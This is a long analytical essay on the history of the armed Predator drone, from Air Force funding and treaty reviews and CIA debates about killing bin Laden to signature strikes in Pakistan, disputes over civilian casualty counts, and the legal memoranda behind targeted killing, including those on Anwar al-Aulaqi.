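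The "new start" rule required the Air Force to notify Congress and get approval before spending money on a project it had not described when requesting the funds. Members had severely criticised the service in 1999 for failing to do this, so its lawyers were careful. On 30 August 2000 the legal office of Air Force Materiel Command forbade all "touch labor", meaning hands-on work, until approval came. Big Safari stopped work on the project for ten days. Congressional leaders approved it on 21 September, and the engineers could start installing hardware.

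This check worked as intended, because no money went to a new project without Congress's knowledge. But Congress learned about the project from the Air Force, which officially called it a demonstration. Dehnert's June briefing had presented the aim as showing that a Predator could carry and fire a weapon. Members who approved a demonstration had not necessarily approved any particular use of the result.

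On 11 July 2001 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the CIA and the Pentagon that the White House wanted Predators "capable of being armed" ready for Afghanistan by 1 September. The same day, the Air Force wrote to ten key members of Congress that it was moving $2.275 million from other programmes "to complete the Hellfire demonstration". The money would modify two more Predators and help develop "useable tactics, techniques and procedures" for firing weapons from drones. The next day, an Air Force general asked the Army to deliver ten Hellfires and three launchers within eight days. The National Security Archive, which published the letters after Whittle obtained them, concludes that the real purpose was to have armed Predators for a potential mission to kill bin Laden.

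Nothing quoted from the letters is false. The Air Force did need tactics for firing missiles from drones, whoever the target was. It could also have replied that there was no mission yet, since the president's senior advisers had not authorised one as of 4 September. Some of the ten members may have known about the hunt for bin Laden from classified briefings. But a member who had only the letter would have thought the Air Force was finishing an experiment, when the White House had set a date for the aircraft to be ready for Afghanistan.

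After the Afghan war began, Congress knowingly funded armed Predators, approving $167.6 million to fit the existing fleet with Hellfires and new sensor turrets and to buy four more aircraft.

### Who described the aircraft

The treaty review had a similar weakness. The Pentagon's policy office, general counsel and Joint Staff signed for treaty compliance, while the Air Force signed for the "program description". This division was sensible because the Air Force knew the aircraft best, but it meant that the reviewers relied on a description from the organisation that wanted the missile. They cleared a series of tests because that was how the Air Force had described the program.

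The treaty lawyers cleared the project "as briefed", but the Air Force had to return to them only if a change in plans raised a concern under one of the three treaties. Switching from a tank in Nevada to a man in Afghanistan would not raise one, because the target does not affect whether a Predator counts as a cruise missile. The lawyers had no reason to ask whom the aircraft would kill, and it would be unfair to blame them for not asking.

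That question would have been closer to the subject of a weapons review, which examines whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare may lawfully be used. The released pages of the Department of Defense certification mention no such review, and Whittle describes only the treaty and new-start clearances. This doesn't prove there was none. The Hellfire had been in service for years, so military lawyers may have reviewed it long before as an anti-tank weapon for helicopters. Such a review would not have covered firing it from a Predator into a house to kill one man.

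## Why the CIA and the Air Force came to rely on drone strikes

The CIA had a particular house in mind because an unarmed Predator had probably filmed bin Laden at his compound near Kandahar in September 2000. *From Threat to Threat*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, covers the government's arguments over the Predator from those flights to the eve of the attacks. Many of the officials involved wanted bin Laden dead but did not want their own agency to fire the missile or pay for the drone.

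### The search for bin Laden in 2000

In 2000 the Navy kept ships in the Arabian Sea that could fire cruise missiles into Afghanistan, but the intelligence on bin Laden's whereabouts was never good enough to use them. Vice Admiral Scott Fry, who directed operations for the Joint Staff, told his officers to find a way to see bin Laden and shorten the delay between a sighting and a strike. They considered putting a powerful telescope on a mountain near one of the training camps, and they considered using the Predator drone. The Predator flights that followed were for reconnaissance, but the planners wanted the pictures so that another weapon could strike bin Laden.

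The CIA and the Pentagon argued over who should pay for the drone flights until the White House made them share the cost, and the CIA agreed to pay for a 60-day trial. On the first flight, 7 September, the crew saw guards around a tall man in a white robe. After a second sighting on 28 September, analysts concluded that he was probably bin Laden. Officials rated 10 of the 15 trial missions successful. Clarke, at the White House, called the pictures "truly astonishing" and wanted more flights to find bin Laden so that the US could attack him with a cruise missile or an air strike.

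No strike followed. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, had already written in the margin of a memo that "more than verified location" would be needed. A cruise missile takes hours to prepare and fly, so Berger wanted to know the pattern of bin Laden's movements for some assurance that he would stay put. The White House now had good pictures of a target but no weapon quick enough to hit him. That gave Clarke his own reason to want the armed Predator, which General Jumper had ordered four months before these flights because of Kosovo.

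### Who would pay and who would fire

Clarke hoped to resume the reconnaissance flights in spring 2001. Cofer Black, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, objected. The Taliban had sent fighter jets after a Predator the previous autumn, and Black feared that they would be "parading a charred Predator in front of CNN" and that the programme would be cancelled before the armed version was ready. Officers on the Joint Staff shared this concern. Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, and her deputy Stephen Hadley went along with them and delayed the flights, even though the Pentagon had bought the Predator for reconnaissance.

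A Predator cost about $3 million. The CIA might be able to borrow some from the Air Force, but they could not agree who would pay if one was lost. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, thought the CIA should, and the CIA disagreed. When Hadley circulated a memo urging agreement, the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, returned it with a handwritten note questioning such an investment before anyone had decided to fly an armed Predator. Clarke complained to Rice about the CIA's "bi-polar mood swings". The sum was very small for either organisation, and McLaughlin's note suggests that the argument was partly about responsibility, since an agency that paid for the aircraft would find it harder to refuse the mission.

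Tenet, the CIA's director, had more serious doubts. "This was new ground," he told the Commission. He questioned who was in the chain of command, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA doing this outside normal military command. Two senior CIA officials, Charles Allen and A. B. Krongard, said that either of them would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do so. A review of the aircraft's new role should have covered Tenet's questions, but they came from the person who might have to carry out that role.

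On 1 August the Deputies Committee, made up of each department's second-ranking officials, concluded that the CIA could legally use a Predator to kill bin Laden or one of his deputies. The committee left its members' superiors to decide who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would fire. The Pentagon's representatives took no position on any of this.

### The meeting of 4 September 2001

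The cabinet-level Principals Committee held its first meeting on al-Qaeda on 4 September 2001, a week before the attacks. It approved a draft presidential directive on al-Qaeda with little discussion, then turned to the Predator. Hadley thought the drone was useful, though perhaps not for immediate use. Rice's staff had advised her that it was not ready, and she talked about using it in spring 2002. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, doubted that bin Laden would be as easy to target as others had suggested, and Paul O'Neill, the treasury secretary, was uneasy about trying to kill an individual. Wolfowitz preferred to go after bin Laden as part of a larger air strike. General Richard Myers, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, emphasised the Predator's value for surveillance.

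Rice said in summary that the government needed the armed Predator but the aircraft was not ready. She added that the military could consider it along with its other options, and that the CIA should consider reconnaissance-only flights. Tenet consulted his staff and then told the CIA to go ahead with the reconnaissance flights.

Fuller writes instead that Bush agreed at this meeting to deploy the armed Predator and put off only the question of who would fire it. The Commission reports no such decision by Bush and says the meeting led only to unarmed flights. The Commission interviewed Bush, Rice and Tenet, so its account is safer to rely on. If Fuller is right, the president had approved the drone's new role before the attacks, which nobody had done in the Commission's account.

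The government was moving in that direction anyway. On 10 September Hadley told Tenet to have the CIA draft new legal authorities for covert action, including authority to capture al-Qaeda's commanders or use lethal force against them. According to the National Security Archive, the core of the Air Force team that had filmed bin Laden was reassembling at CIA headquarters on the morning of the attacks.

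### The first strikes

Six days later Bush signed a secret finding that let the CIA kill listed terrorists, and on 7 October the CIA and Air Force team tried and failed to kill Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. Defense Priorities' *Reevaluating US targeted killing policy* (2024) counts this as the first known targeted killing operation after 11 September. In August the deputies had discussed killing bin Laden and his lieutenants, and Omar was neither. Targeting him was unsurprising, since the United States was by then at war with the Taliban, but it meant that the set of possible targets had grown before the aircraft fired its first missile.

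On 4 February 2002 a CIA Predator killed three men near Zhawar Kili, an old guerrilla base in eastern Afghanistan. The crew had been looking for bin Laden, and they fired because one of the men was tall and American officials thought it might be him. Local people said the men had been collecting scrap metal. The Pentagon maintained that the target was appropriate but conceded that it did not know who the men were.

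The strike in Yemen on 3 November 2002 was more precise. A missile from a CIA Predator hit a car and killed six people, including Abu Ali al-Harithi, whom the United States suspected of helping to organise the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Monthly Updates on the Covert War* lists it as the first recorded drone strike outside Afghanistan. The strike was new because it took place in a country where the United States was not fighting a war.

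The Air Force's reliance on the armed drone is easier to explain, because its crews in Afghanistan mostly used the aircraft as Jumper had intended, against fleeting targets. These strikes far outnumbered covert ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama’s covert drone war in numbers* (2017) counts 1,071 American air strikes in Afghanistan in 2016, most of them apparently by drones, and three in Pakistan.

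### Signature strikes in Pakistan

The CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan began with a deal. On 17 June 2004 the agency killed Nek Mohammad, a Taliban commander whom Pakistan's government wanted dead, and in return got access to Pakistani airspace to hunt its own enemies. *The Bush Years*, a log by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, cites a later New York Times report that under the deal Pakistan's intelligence service would approve each strike and the drones would stay within narrow parts of the tribal areas.

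Strikes were rare for several years and aimed mostly at men the CIA could name. The Los Angeles Times' *Infographic* (2015), which uses the Bureau's data, shows one in 2004, three in 2005, two in 2006 and five in 2007. The number rose to 38 in 2008. The head of the Counterterrorist Center, whom the press called "Roger", had been pressing for such an increase since 2006. He argued that occasional strikes let al-Qaeda recover and that the CIA had to strike "at a pace they could not absorb".

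A list of known leaders cannot supply enough targets for a campaign at that pace. From about 2008 the CIA also carried out signature strikes, on people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern, such as armed men training in a compound or driving towards the Afghan border. A crew watched a group for hours or days, analysts compared the group's behaviour with the pattern, and the CIA could fire if the match was close enough.

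This needed more aircraft, because in 2006 the CIA had sometimes had only three working Predators in Pakistan, but it needed no new kind of hardware. The camera, missile and satellite link did the same jobs as before, but the CIA changed the evidence it required before firing. Long hours of video had previously helped analysts confirm who a man was, and now his behaviour on the video could be enough to make him a target. A drone built for surveillance was unusually good at collecting this sort of evidence, so its original role made the second widening possible, as it had the first.

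The drone programme began with a handful of al-Qaeda leaders but came to kill mostly other people. In an article carried by World Can't Wait (2011), Peter Bergen of New America, a Washington think tank, estimated that 94% of the dead were lower-level militants. Former CIA officials who thought the programme essential said they had seldom recognised the names of those killed over the past year. The CIA could still have known who a low-ranking militant was.

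The purpose of the drone campaign in Pakistan had also shifted. The government had originally wanted armed drones to stop al-Qaeda from attacking the United States. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) connects the campaign's peak in 2010 with the roughly 100,000 American soldiers then in Afghanistan, whom the CIA was protecting by attacking fighters on the Pakistani side of the border. The two purposes overlapped because some of the groups fighting those soldiers also sheltered al-Qaeda.

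The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also describes "double-tap" strikes, in which the CIA attacked, waited for people to come to the wreckage and attacked again. It treats these as a type of signature strike because people became targets by coming to the wreckage. Some of these people were Taliban fighters, but the Bureau's field investigations found that scores were civilians.

Signature strikes fit Koops's definition of function creep better than anything else in the Predator's history. To outsiders they looked like any other drone strike, and the government acknowledged neither kind, so the public had little chance to notice or debate the change. It was not even clear when signature strikes ended. Ross, Woods and Serle (2013) wrote that the CIA had apparently abandoned them in Pakistan in 2012, but according to the campaign group Reprieve, it emerged in 2015 that Obama had secretly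 let them continue there.

### Counting strikes and civilian deaths

The Bureau recorded 51 strikes and between 167 and 332 civilian deaths in Pakistan during Bush's presidency. Across Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, it counted 57 strikes under Bush and 563 under Obama, with more in Obama's first year than in Bush's eight years in office.

The table gives yearly figures for Pakistan, where most of the covert strikes took place. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures come mainly from its *Pakistan* logs for 2009, 2010 and 2011. Its 2012 figures come from Ross and colleagues, and its 2013 figures from Ross and Serle (2014). New America's figures come from Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016).

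| Year | Strikes (Bureau) | Civilians killed (Bureau) | Strikes (New America) | Civilians killed (New America) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, under Obama | 52 | 100–210 | 52 | 57–67 |
| 2010 | 128 | 89–197 | 100 | 14–19 |
| 2011 | 75 | 52–152 | 72 | 49–63 |
| 2012 | 50 | At least 2.5% of all deaths | 48 | 4–5 |
| 2013 | 27 | None confirmed | 26 | 3–5 |

New America's figure of 100 strikes for 2010 is probably too low. New America later gave 122, which fits much better with the 353 strikes that its *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) attributes to Obama. If the table leaves out strikes, it may also leave out civilians who died in them.

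In July 2016 the government published its own count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). It gives 473 strikes from 20 January 2009 to the end of 2015 and puts the dead at 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. For the same period, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gives 380 to 801 civilian deaths, and New America's yearly figures, which include Yemen and Somalia, total 216 to 254.

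The government's and the Bureau's minimum death totals are very close, so they disagree mainly about who the dead were. ODNI argues that the government has intelligence that outsiders lack and may know that someone the press called a civilian belonged to an armed group. A person could count as a member if he did work like a soldier's for the group, gave orders within it or otherwise acted as part of it. ODNI denies that the government treated every man of military age near a target as a combatant, and says that its range includes people whose status it could not establish.

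This is a reasonable explanation of part of the gap. But it is weaker for signature strikes, because the reviewers used intelligence collected before a strike as well as after it. If analysts misread a man's behaviour and he was killed as a result, reviewers relying on the same misreading could count him as a combatant. Outsiders can't check how often this happened, since ODNI gave only totals, without a list of strikes or a breakdown by country or year.

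The outside counts have their own problems. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's dataset, *US drone strikes in Pakistan*, includes strikes reported by at least two credible sources and uses the lowest and highest casualty figures in those reports. The resulting ranges are wide, and the counts depend on reporters who often could not reach the places they were covering. The Columbia Human Rights Clinic reviewed the press coverage of strikes in Pakistan in 2011 and found that two of the three main trackers had significantly and consistently underestimated how many civilians might have died. Other estimates were too high. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA’s Predator Drone Campaign* (2010) cites a Pakistani newspaper report that implied that 98% of the dead were civilians, far more than any of the trackers found.

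A single strike can also change the total substantially. In October 2006, missiles destroyed a religious school at Chenegai, near the Afghan border. The Bureau counts 80 to 82 civilians among the dead, nearly half its minimum civilian count for Bush's whole presidency, and a Pakistani newspaper printed the names and ages of 69 children. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, later insisted that the dead were militants in training. If he was right, the early campaign killed far fewer civilians than the Bureau's count suggests.

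Even so, the official figures are probably too low. Dawn's *Secret govt document reveals scores of civilians killed in US drone strikes* describes a secret Pakistani government document that lists at least 147 civilians among 746 people killed between 2006 and late 2009. Chenegai probably accounts for more than half of those civilian deaths. The Long War Journal's *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (2009) counts 94 civilian deaths and reports that an American official put the number at about 20 in December 2009. The official may have meant a shorter period. But the Pakistani figure came from officials' own field research, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a secret document.

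### What the agencies gained from drone strikes

If a Predator was lost, there was no dead pilot and no prisoner for the Taliban to put on television. Clinton once mused to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs about dropping "black ninjas" into bin Laden's camp from helicopters, but nobody had a good way to get soldiers in and out. Officials also rejected a CIA proposal to base its own people in northern Afghanistan as too risky. Drones avoided these problems, but so did cruise missiles, which the United States had been able to use since 1998. Presidents preferred drones to raids because drones had no pilot aboard. Unlike a cruise missile, a drone also let its crew keep watching until they fired.

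Detention gave the CIA another reason to prefer killing. In 2004 an internal report harshly criticised abuses in the CIA's secret prisons, and the bargain over Nek Mohammad came a month later. That deal "paved the way" for the agency to go from capturing terrorists to killing them, according to the New York Times report that the Bureau quotes. In May 2005 the CIA killed Haitham al-Yemeni, an al-Qaeda explosives expert, after watching him for more than a week, and it is unclear why nobody tried to capture him. But the CIA carried out only eleven strikes in Pakistan between the prison report and the end of 2007. If problems with detention had been the main reason for the campaign, it should have grown much sooner.

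Before the September 11 attacks, rivalry with the Army drew the Air Force to the Predator, while a shortage of money put the CIA off it. The Air Force fought hard for the aircraft. It took over the flights in Bosnia from the Army in 1996, and within a month its pilots had crashed one. Army commanders complained about the service they were getting, and in a report of April 1997 the Air Force said it suspected the Army of trying to take the Predator back. Having won control, the Air Force had good reason to show what the aircraft could do. The CIA spent 2000 and 2001 trying to avoid paying for it. The agency's bin Laden unit had overspent its budget by 40% during the alert around the millennium, and CIA managers wanted money for officers and foreign stations. Budgets explain the CIA's reluctance before the attacks better than they explain its enthusiasm afterwards. The agency did keep its drone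 programme once it had one. Obama tried to limit it to providing intelligence and leave the killing to the military, but the Trump administration put it back in charge of strikes.

There is less direct evidence that the CIA measured success in militants killed. Roger's argument was about pace, which made the number of strikes a goal in itself. A count of dead militants is also easier to produce than evidence of a plot that never happened. Relying on that count would favour signature strikes, because low-ranking fighters are much easier to find than leaders. But strikes in Pakistan fell from 128 in 2010 to 27 in 2013 and three in 2016, which an agency that only wanted a high count would not have willingly allowed. New America attributes the fall to the troop withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Pakistani army offensive and the damage already done to al-Qaeda, while Ross and Serle stress growing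 opposition from Pakistan's politicians and generals.

Secrecy reduced the consequences of mistakes for the United States. Under the 2004 bargain, the United States would never acknowledge a strike, and Pakistan would claim it or say nothing. "In Pakistan, things fall out of the sky all the time," Musharraf told a CIA officer. Pakistan's army claimed the first strike as its own and also claimed the one at Chenegai. A Musharraf aide later admitted that they had thought claiming the Chenegai strike would be "less damaging" than naming the Americans. In December 2005 a photographer, Hayatullah Khan, recorded the remains of a Hellfire at the site of a strike that Pakistan had not attributed to the United States. Unknown men kidnapped Khan days later and murdered him. The official count of civilian deaths came twelve years after the first strike in Pakistan.

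Secrecy also affected people inside the government. Reprieve notes that Cameron Munter, the ambassador to Pakistan in 2011, reportedly complained "bitterly" to Washington that the programme was out of control. As ambassador, he could at least see the consequences, but most of the officials and legislators who might have objected to signature strikes had much less information.

### Whether the attacks of 11 September explain it

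A simpler explanation is that the September 11 attacks removed the objections. On 4 September Rice was talking about the following spring, and 33 days later a crew was firing missiles over Kandahar. Tenet, who had disagreed with Clarke about the armed Predator, became "a Predator disciple", in the National Security Archive's words. Nobody seems to have found new answers to most of Tenet's questions in those weeks. The finding of 17 September gave the CIA the authority he had said it lacked, and his other questions no longer caused delay.

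Fuller sees drone killing as the fulfilment of an old ambition, and denies that it resulted from an overly militarised response to the shock of the 11 September attacks. Yet in Fuller's account, resistance to a CIA role "could not stand the pressure for retribution" after the attacks. The two points are compatible. By 10 September the government had a nearly finished weapon, a trained team, a legal conclusion and a request for new authorities, and the attacks led it to act on them. Without the attacks it might well have fired at bin Laden in 2002, but probably with much more argument about who should fire and who else could be a target.

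The shock of the September 11 attacks explains much less about the increase in strikes from 2008. By then the attacks were seven years in the past, and the CIA had been able to carry out more strikes in Pakistan since 2004. The war in Afghanistan, Roger's campaign inside the CIA and a larger drone fleet better explain the timing. Institutional incentives mattered because they removed reasons to refuse a strike. Officials risked no pilots, had no prisoners to hold and did not have to acknowledge the strikes. As with the Swedish surveillance laws, the role of drones drifted after an initial shock.

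### Whether drones killed fewer civilians than the alternatives

Obama's officials called drone strikes "exceptionally surgical and precise". Defenders add that a drone's crew can watch a house for days, wait for a family to leave and use a missile much smaller than a jet's bomb. The worst strike of Obama's first year supports their argument, because Just Security's data list it as a missile strike, not a drone strike. American forces hit a camp in Yemen with cluster munitions and killed 55 people, including 21 children and 12 women.

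An article in Common Dreams (2016) tests the claim with the government's own numbers. If 64 civilians died in 473 strikes, that is about one civilian death for every seven strikes. United Nations data for Afghanistan in 2014 showed one for every 11 international air strikes, so by this comparison the covert campaign killed more civilians per strike than ordinary bombing.

But the comparison depends heavily on that one attack in Yemen. If the government's 64 includes the 33 women and children who died there, the other 472 strikes killed as few as 31 civilians, or one for every 15 strikes, a lower rate than in Afghanistan. The government's upper figure of 116 gives one for every six, a higher rate than in Afghanistan, and the Bureau's minimum of 380 gives a higher rate still. Drones also carried out many of the strikes in Afghanistan, so the figures compare a secret campaign with a military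 one that had its own rules, rather than drones with other aircraft.

Drones allow their crews to be careful, but whether crews are careful seems to depend heavily on those rules. Ross and Serle, in *Most US drone strikes in Pakistan attack houses*, found that the CIA hit homes more often than any other kind of target. In Afghanistan, commanders had banned drone strikes on buildings since 2008 in all but the most urgent situations. Ross and colleagues found that the civilian share of deaths in Pakistan fell from more than 14% in 2011 to about 2.5% in 2012, based on minimum figures. The CIA was flying much the same aircraft in both years, so most of the improvement must have come from its choice of targets.

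Comparing civilian deaths per strike also assumes that without drones the United States would have attacked the same people by other means. In many cases it probably would not have attacked at all. It would never have sent 128 ground raids or bombing missions into Pakistan in 2010. In September 2000, the Clinton administration saw bin Laden, the man in the white robe, but had no armed drone available and did not fire. Defenders of drone strikes can fairly answer that this was a terrible outcome, since he went on to have nearly 3,000 people killed. But that argument is much stronger for bin Laden than for the lower-level fighters who, by Bergen's estimate, made up 94% of the dead.

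## The legal memoranda and presidential rules on targeted killing

When CIA officials argued in 2001 about who could fire at bin Laden, they were working under a presidential ban on assassination in Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed on 4 December 1981. Section 2.11 forbids anyone who works for the US government to "engage in, or conspire to engage in, assassination", but the order does not define the term.

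In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots against foreign leaders and called for a statute against assassination. The statute would have protected leaders of insurgent forces and political parties as well as government officials. The ban would have lifted only in a declared war or when the president used force under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits military action without Congress's approval. President Gerald Ford preempted the statute in February 1976 by issuing an executive order with a one-sentence ban. *Death by Reinterpretation* (Trenta, 2021) found that Ford's White House deliberately kept the wording vague to avoid constraining later presidents. President Jimmy Carter kept the ban in his 1978 order, but some of President Ronald Reagan's staff wanted to drop it. On a copy of Carter's order, one of them wrote beside the ban that Reagan "doesn't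 have to say this".

### How the CIA narrowed the ban under William Casey

After the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983, William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, wanted to attack terrorists before they struck again. Casey asked whether the United States was "engaged in assassination" every time an Afghan rebel killed a Soviet rifleman. John McMahon, the deputy director, replied that the administration could not "have it both ways". McMahon argued that Reagan should lift the ban on assassination if he wanted terrorists killed, because otherwise the CIA would take the blame. Casey told Stanley Sporkin, the agency's chief lawyer, to "find me a legal way to do it".

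According to Trenta, Sporkin advised that the ban did not apply to counterterrorism, and that a killing was an assassination only if the victim was a head of state. Both points contradicted the Church committee. In an April 1984 directive, Reagan ordered the CIA to develop "capabilities for the pre-emptive neutralization of anti-American terrorist groups" (Federation of American Scientists, *Reagan Directive on “Pre-emptive Neutralization” of Terrorists*, 2012).

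The underlying argument was that a state that strikes terrorists before they attack is acting in self-defence, which is not assassination. W. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, set this out more carefully in the Department of the Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (November 1989). He concluded that the ban on assassination did not cover military force against legitimate targets in wartime or, under certain conditions, against similar targets in peacetime. On this view, a well-organised terrorist group was much like a conventional army, and a country had the same right to defend itself against either.

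Self-defence is an awkward basis for killing a particular person, because it demands strong evidence of the threat that person poses. As Smith (2022) recounts in *Drones as Techno-legal Assemblages*, the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, turned instead to the law of war, which requires less evidence before a soldier may treat someone as a target. Government lawyers later used both arguments, which made their position harder to challenge, because a critic who showed that no attack was imminent still had to show that there was no war.

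### What the finding and the statute of September 2001 allowed

Before a covert action, the president must sign a "finding" that authorises it, and the government must notify Congress. Presidents can extend an existing finding through a memorandum of notification. Clinton signed one in December 1999 that let the CIA use foreign allies to detain bin Laden's lieutenants. The 9/11 Commission describes the memorandum as an authority to capture, not to kill, although it allowed lethal force if necessary.

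The memorandum that Bush signed on 17 September 2001 went further, but it is still classified and only parts of it are public. *Decl. of Dror Ladin Exhibit 14* (2016), an official history of the CIA's detention programme available as a court exhibit, quotes the passage on capturing and detaining people who posed a "continuing, serious threat of violence or death". The national-security blog emptywheel records that the government treated even the title as secret for years.

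Most of what the public knows about the authority to kill comes from journalists. In one account that emptywheel quotes, Tenet brought the president a draft that would let the CIA use every covert instrument, "including deadly force", and presented it as a modification of a counterterrorism finding that Reagan had signed in 1986. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2017), White House and CIA lawyers reconciled this authority with the assassination ban by adopting the Clinton administration's position that the ban did not protect people whom the government had linked to terrorism. They added that the ban did not apply in wartime.

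The Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), a public law enacted a day later, lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or people he determines "planned, authorized, committed or aided" the September 11 attacks, or harboured those who did. Its stated aim is to prevent further attacks by the same enemies. It sets no geographical limit and does not mention groups that joined al-Qaeda's cause later.

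### The two memoranda on Anwar al-Aulaqi

Neither document settled whether the government could deliberately kill an American citizen. That question went to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department whose opinions bind the executive branch. Officials who act on an OLC opinion have little reason to fear that the department will prosecute them. In 2010 OLC's acting head, David Barron, signed two memoranda about Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American in Yemen whom the government considered a leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP). A drone strike killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011.

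The shorter memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Lethal Operation Against Shaykh Anwar Aulaqi* (2010), is dated 19 February and answers a question about a proposed CIA strike. Barron wrote that it confirmed advice OLC had already given orally. It concluded that an official could reasonably decide that the strike would violate neither the assassination ban nor al-Aulaqi's constitutional rights. The censors blacked out most of the reasoning but left the claim that killings in self-defence are not assassinations, a position Casey had held a quarter of a century earlier.

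Barron's second memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (16 July 2010), deals mainly with whether the people who carried out the strike would be guilty of murder.

A 1994 law makes it a crime for one American to kill another abroad. It grew out of a case in which an American suspected of murdering an American teacher in South Korea returned home, and neither country could prosecute. The law takes its definition of murder from an older statute that covers only "unlawful" killing. Barron argued that Congress used that word to exclude killings that the law traditionally regarded as justified.

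One traditional justification for breaking a law, known as public authority, is that an official was doing a public duty. It allows the driver of a fire engine to break the speed limit, and it is why a soldier who kills an enemy in battle is not a murderer. Barron conceded that few courts had considered how far this justification protects officials, and that Congress can write criminal laws that bind the government. But he found no sign that Congress meant to do so in 1994, when it was concerned with private murderers.

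**Lawful conduct of war.** The justification would cover a military strike if it was a lawful act of war, and Barron argued on three grounds that it was. Congress had authorised force against al-Qaeda, and AQAP was either part of al-Qaeda or fighting alongside it. The Supreme Court had accepted in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, although al-Qaeda is not a state. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the court had let the military detain an American accused of fighting for the Taliban, because detaining enemies is a normal part of war. Killing them is also a normal part of war, so Barron reasoned that citizenship did not protect al-Aulaqi from attack.

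The location was a harder problem, because Yemen was far from the main fighting. Some international lawyers hold that the law of war applies in a country only once the violence there is intense and prolonged. Barron had "not come across any authority" for applying such a rule when an enemy sets up a base in a new country. He acknowledged that there was little authority for the opposite view either, so he relied on the facts that AQAP was organised, trained its members in Yemen and planned attacks on the United States from there. He limited his conclusion to Yemen.

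The strike also had to follow the rules of war on targeting. The Pentagon assured OLC that it would try to minimise civilian casualties, that anyone in the chain of command could call off the strike, and that it would accept al-Aulaqi's surrender. The published text discusses the drone itself in only one sentence, which quotes a State Department lawyer saying that the law of war does not prohibit "pilotless aircraft". Arming the Predator had taken months of engineering and a treaty review, but Barron's legal analysis hardly depended on what fired the missile.

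The CIA is not part of the armed forces, so its officers lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution under the law of the country where they kill. In *The Al-Aulaqi OLC Memo*, a summary written the day the memorandum was released, Wittes (2014) found the section on the CIA "impossible to parse" because of the redactions. Two of its arguments are still readable. Barron wrote that a killing that otherwise complies with the law of war does not become a war crime just because a civilian official carries it out. He also thought that Congress could not have meant to let the military make this strike but forbid the CIA "a virtually identical attack on the same target".

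This still requires the CIA to have some authority of its own, and the words identifying that authority appear to be blacked out. emptywheel's *The Awlaki Killing Really Was Done Just on Presidential Authority* (2014) argues that the authority was the 2001 finding, not the AUMF. That is plausible, because the CIA's general counsel, Stephen Preston, had said in a speech that the agency would look for presidential authorisation under the covert-action rules. If so, the published part of the argument depends partly on a document that the public cannot read.

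**The Constitution.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take a person's life without due process of law. To decide how much process al-Aulaqi was due, Barron used a balancing test that the Supreme Court had applied in *Hamdi*. It weighs the private interest at stake against the government's interest and the burden of providing more procedure. The private interest here was al-Aulaqi's life. Barron concluded that the government owed him no further process, at least where four conditions held:

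- his activities posed a "continued and imminent" threat to Americans;
- the highest intelligence officials had reviewed the facts;
- capturing him was not feasible;
- the agencies kept checking whether it had become feasible.

A similar balance applied under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. If police cannot otherwise stop a fleeing suspect who threatens serious harm, they may shoot. Barron thought a wartime strike on an enemy planner was at least as reasonable.

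### The white paper on "imminent" threats

The public version of the July memorandum does not explain what "imminent" means, but a Justice Department white paper that NBC News obtained in February 2013 does. The white paper concerns any American who is a "senior operational leader" of al-Qaeda or an associated force. *Five Takeaways from the Newly Released Drone Memo* (Kaufman, 2014) quotes its key passage, in which the department's lawyers wrote that an imminent threat does not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" will happen "in the immediate future". The Washington Times (2013) reported that involvement in earlier violence could be enough if the person had not renounced the views behind it.

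In ordinary English, an imminent attack is one about to happen. In the white paper, "imminent" means something closer to "this person is a standing danger". That can remain true for years, so the word still limits whom the government may strike but no longer limits when.

A serious argument supports the broader reading. Smith reports the view of the international lawyer Michael Schmitt and others that a state may act when its last good chance to defend itself is about to pass. A government may know that a man organises bombings and where he is today, but not when the next bomb will go off. If it waits to find out, it could lose him. The argument is strong when the man is actively planning attacks and is very hard to find, but weaker if officials can watch him for months, as a surveillance drone lets them do.

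### The main objections and OLC's answers

Kaufman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objects that Barron's conclusions depend on "the facts represented to us". The agencies that wanted to carry out the strike supplied those facts, the public version leaves them out, and no court checked them. The First Amendment Coalition, which obtained the February memorandum, asks whether anyone but the president could question what the CIA had told the lawyers. The treaty lawyers who cleared the armed Predator "as briefed" by the Air Force had also relied on an interested agency's account.

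OLC was not an investigative body. Lawyers normally advise on the facts their clients give them, and Barron was explicit that he was doing so. But clients in most other fields know that a court may later examine those facts. Here, the government argued that courts should stay out of the decision altogether. Without a judge to review the facts later, the lawyers' assumption that they were correct became very important.

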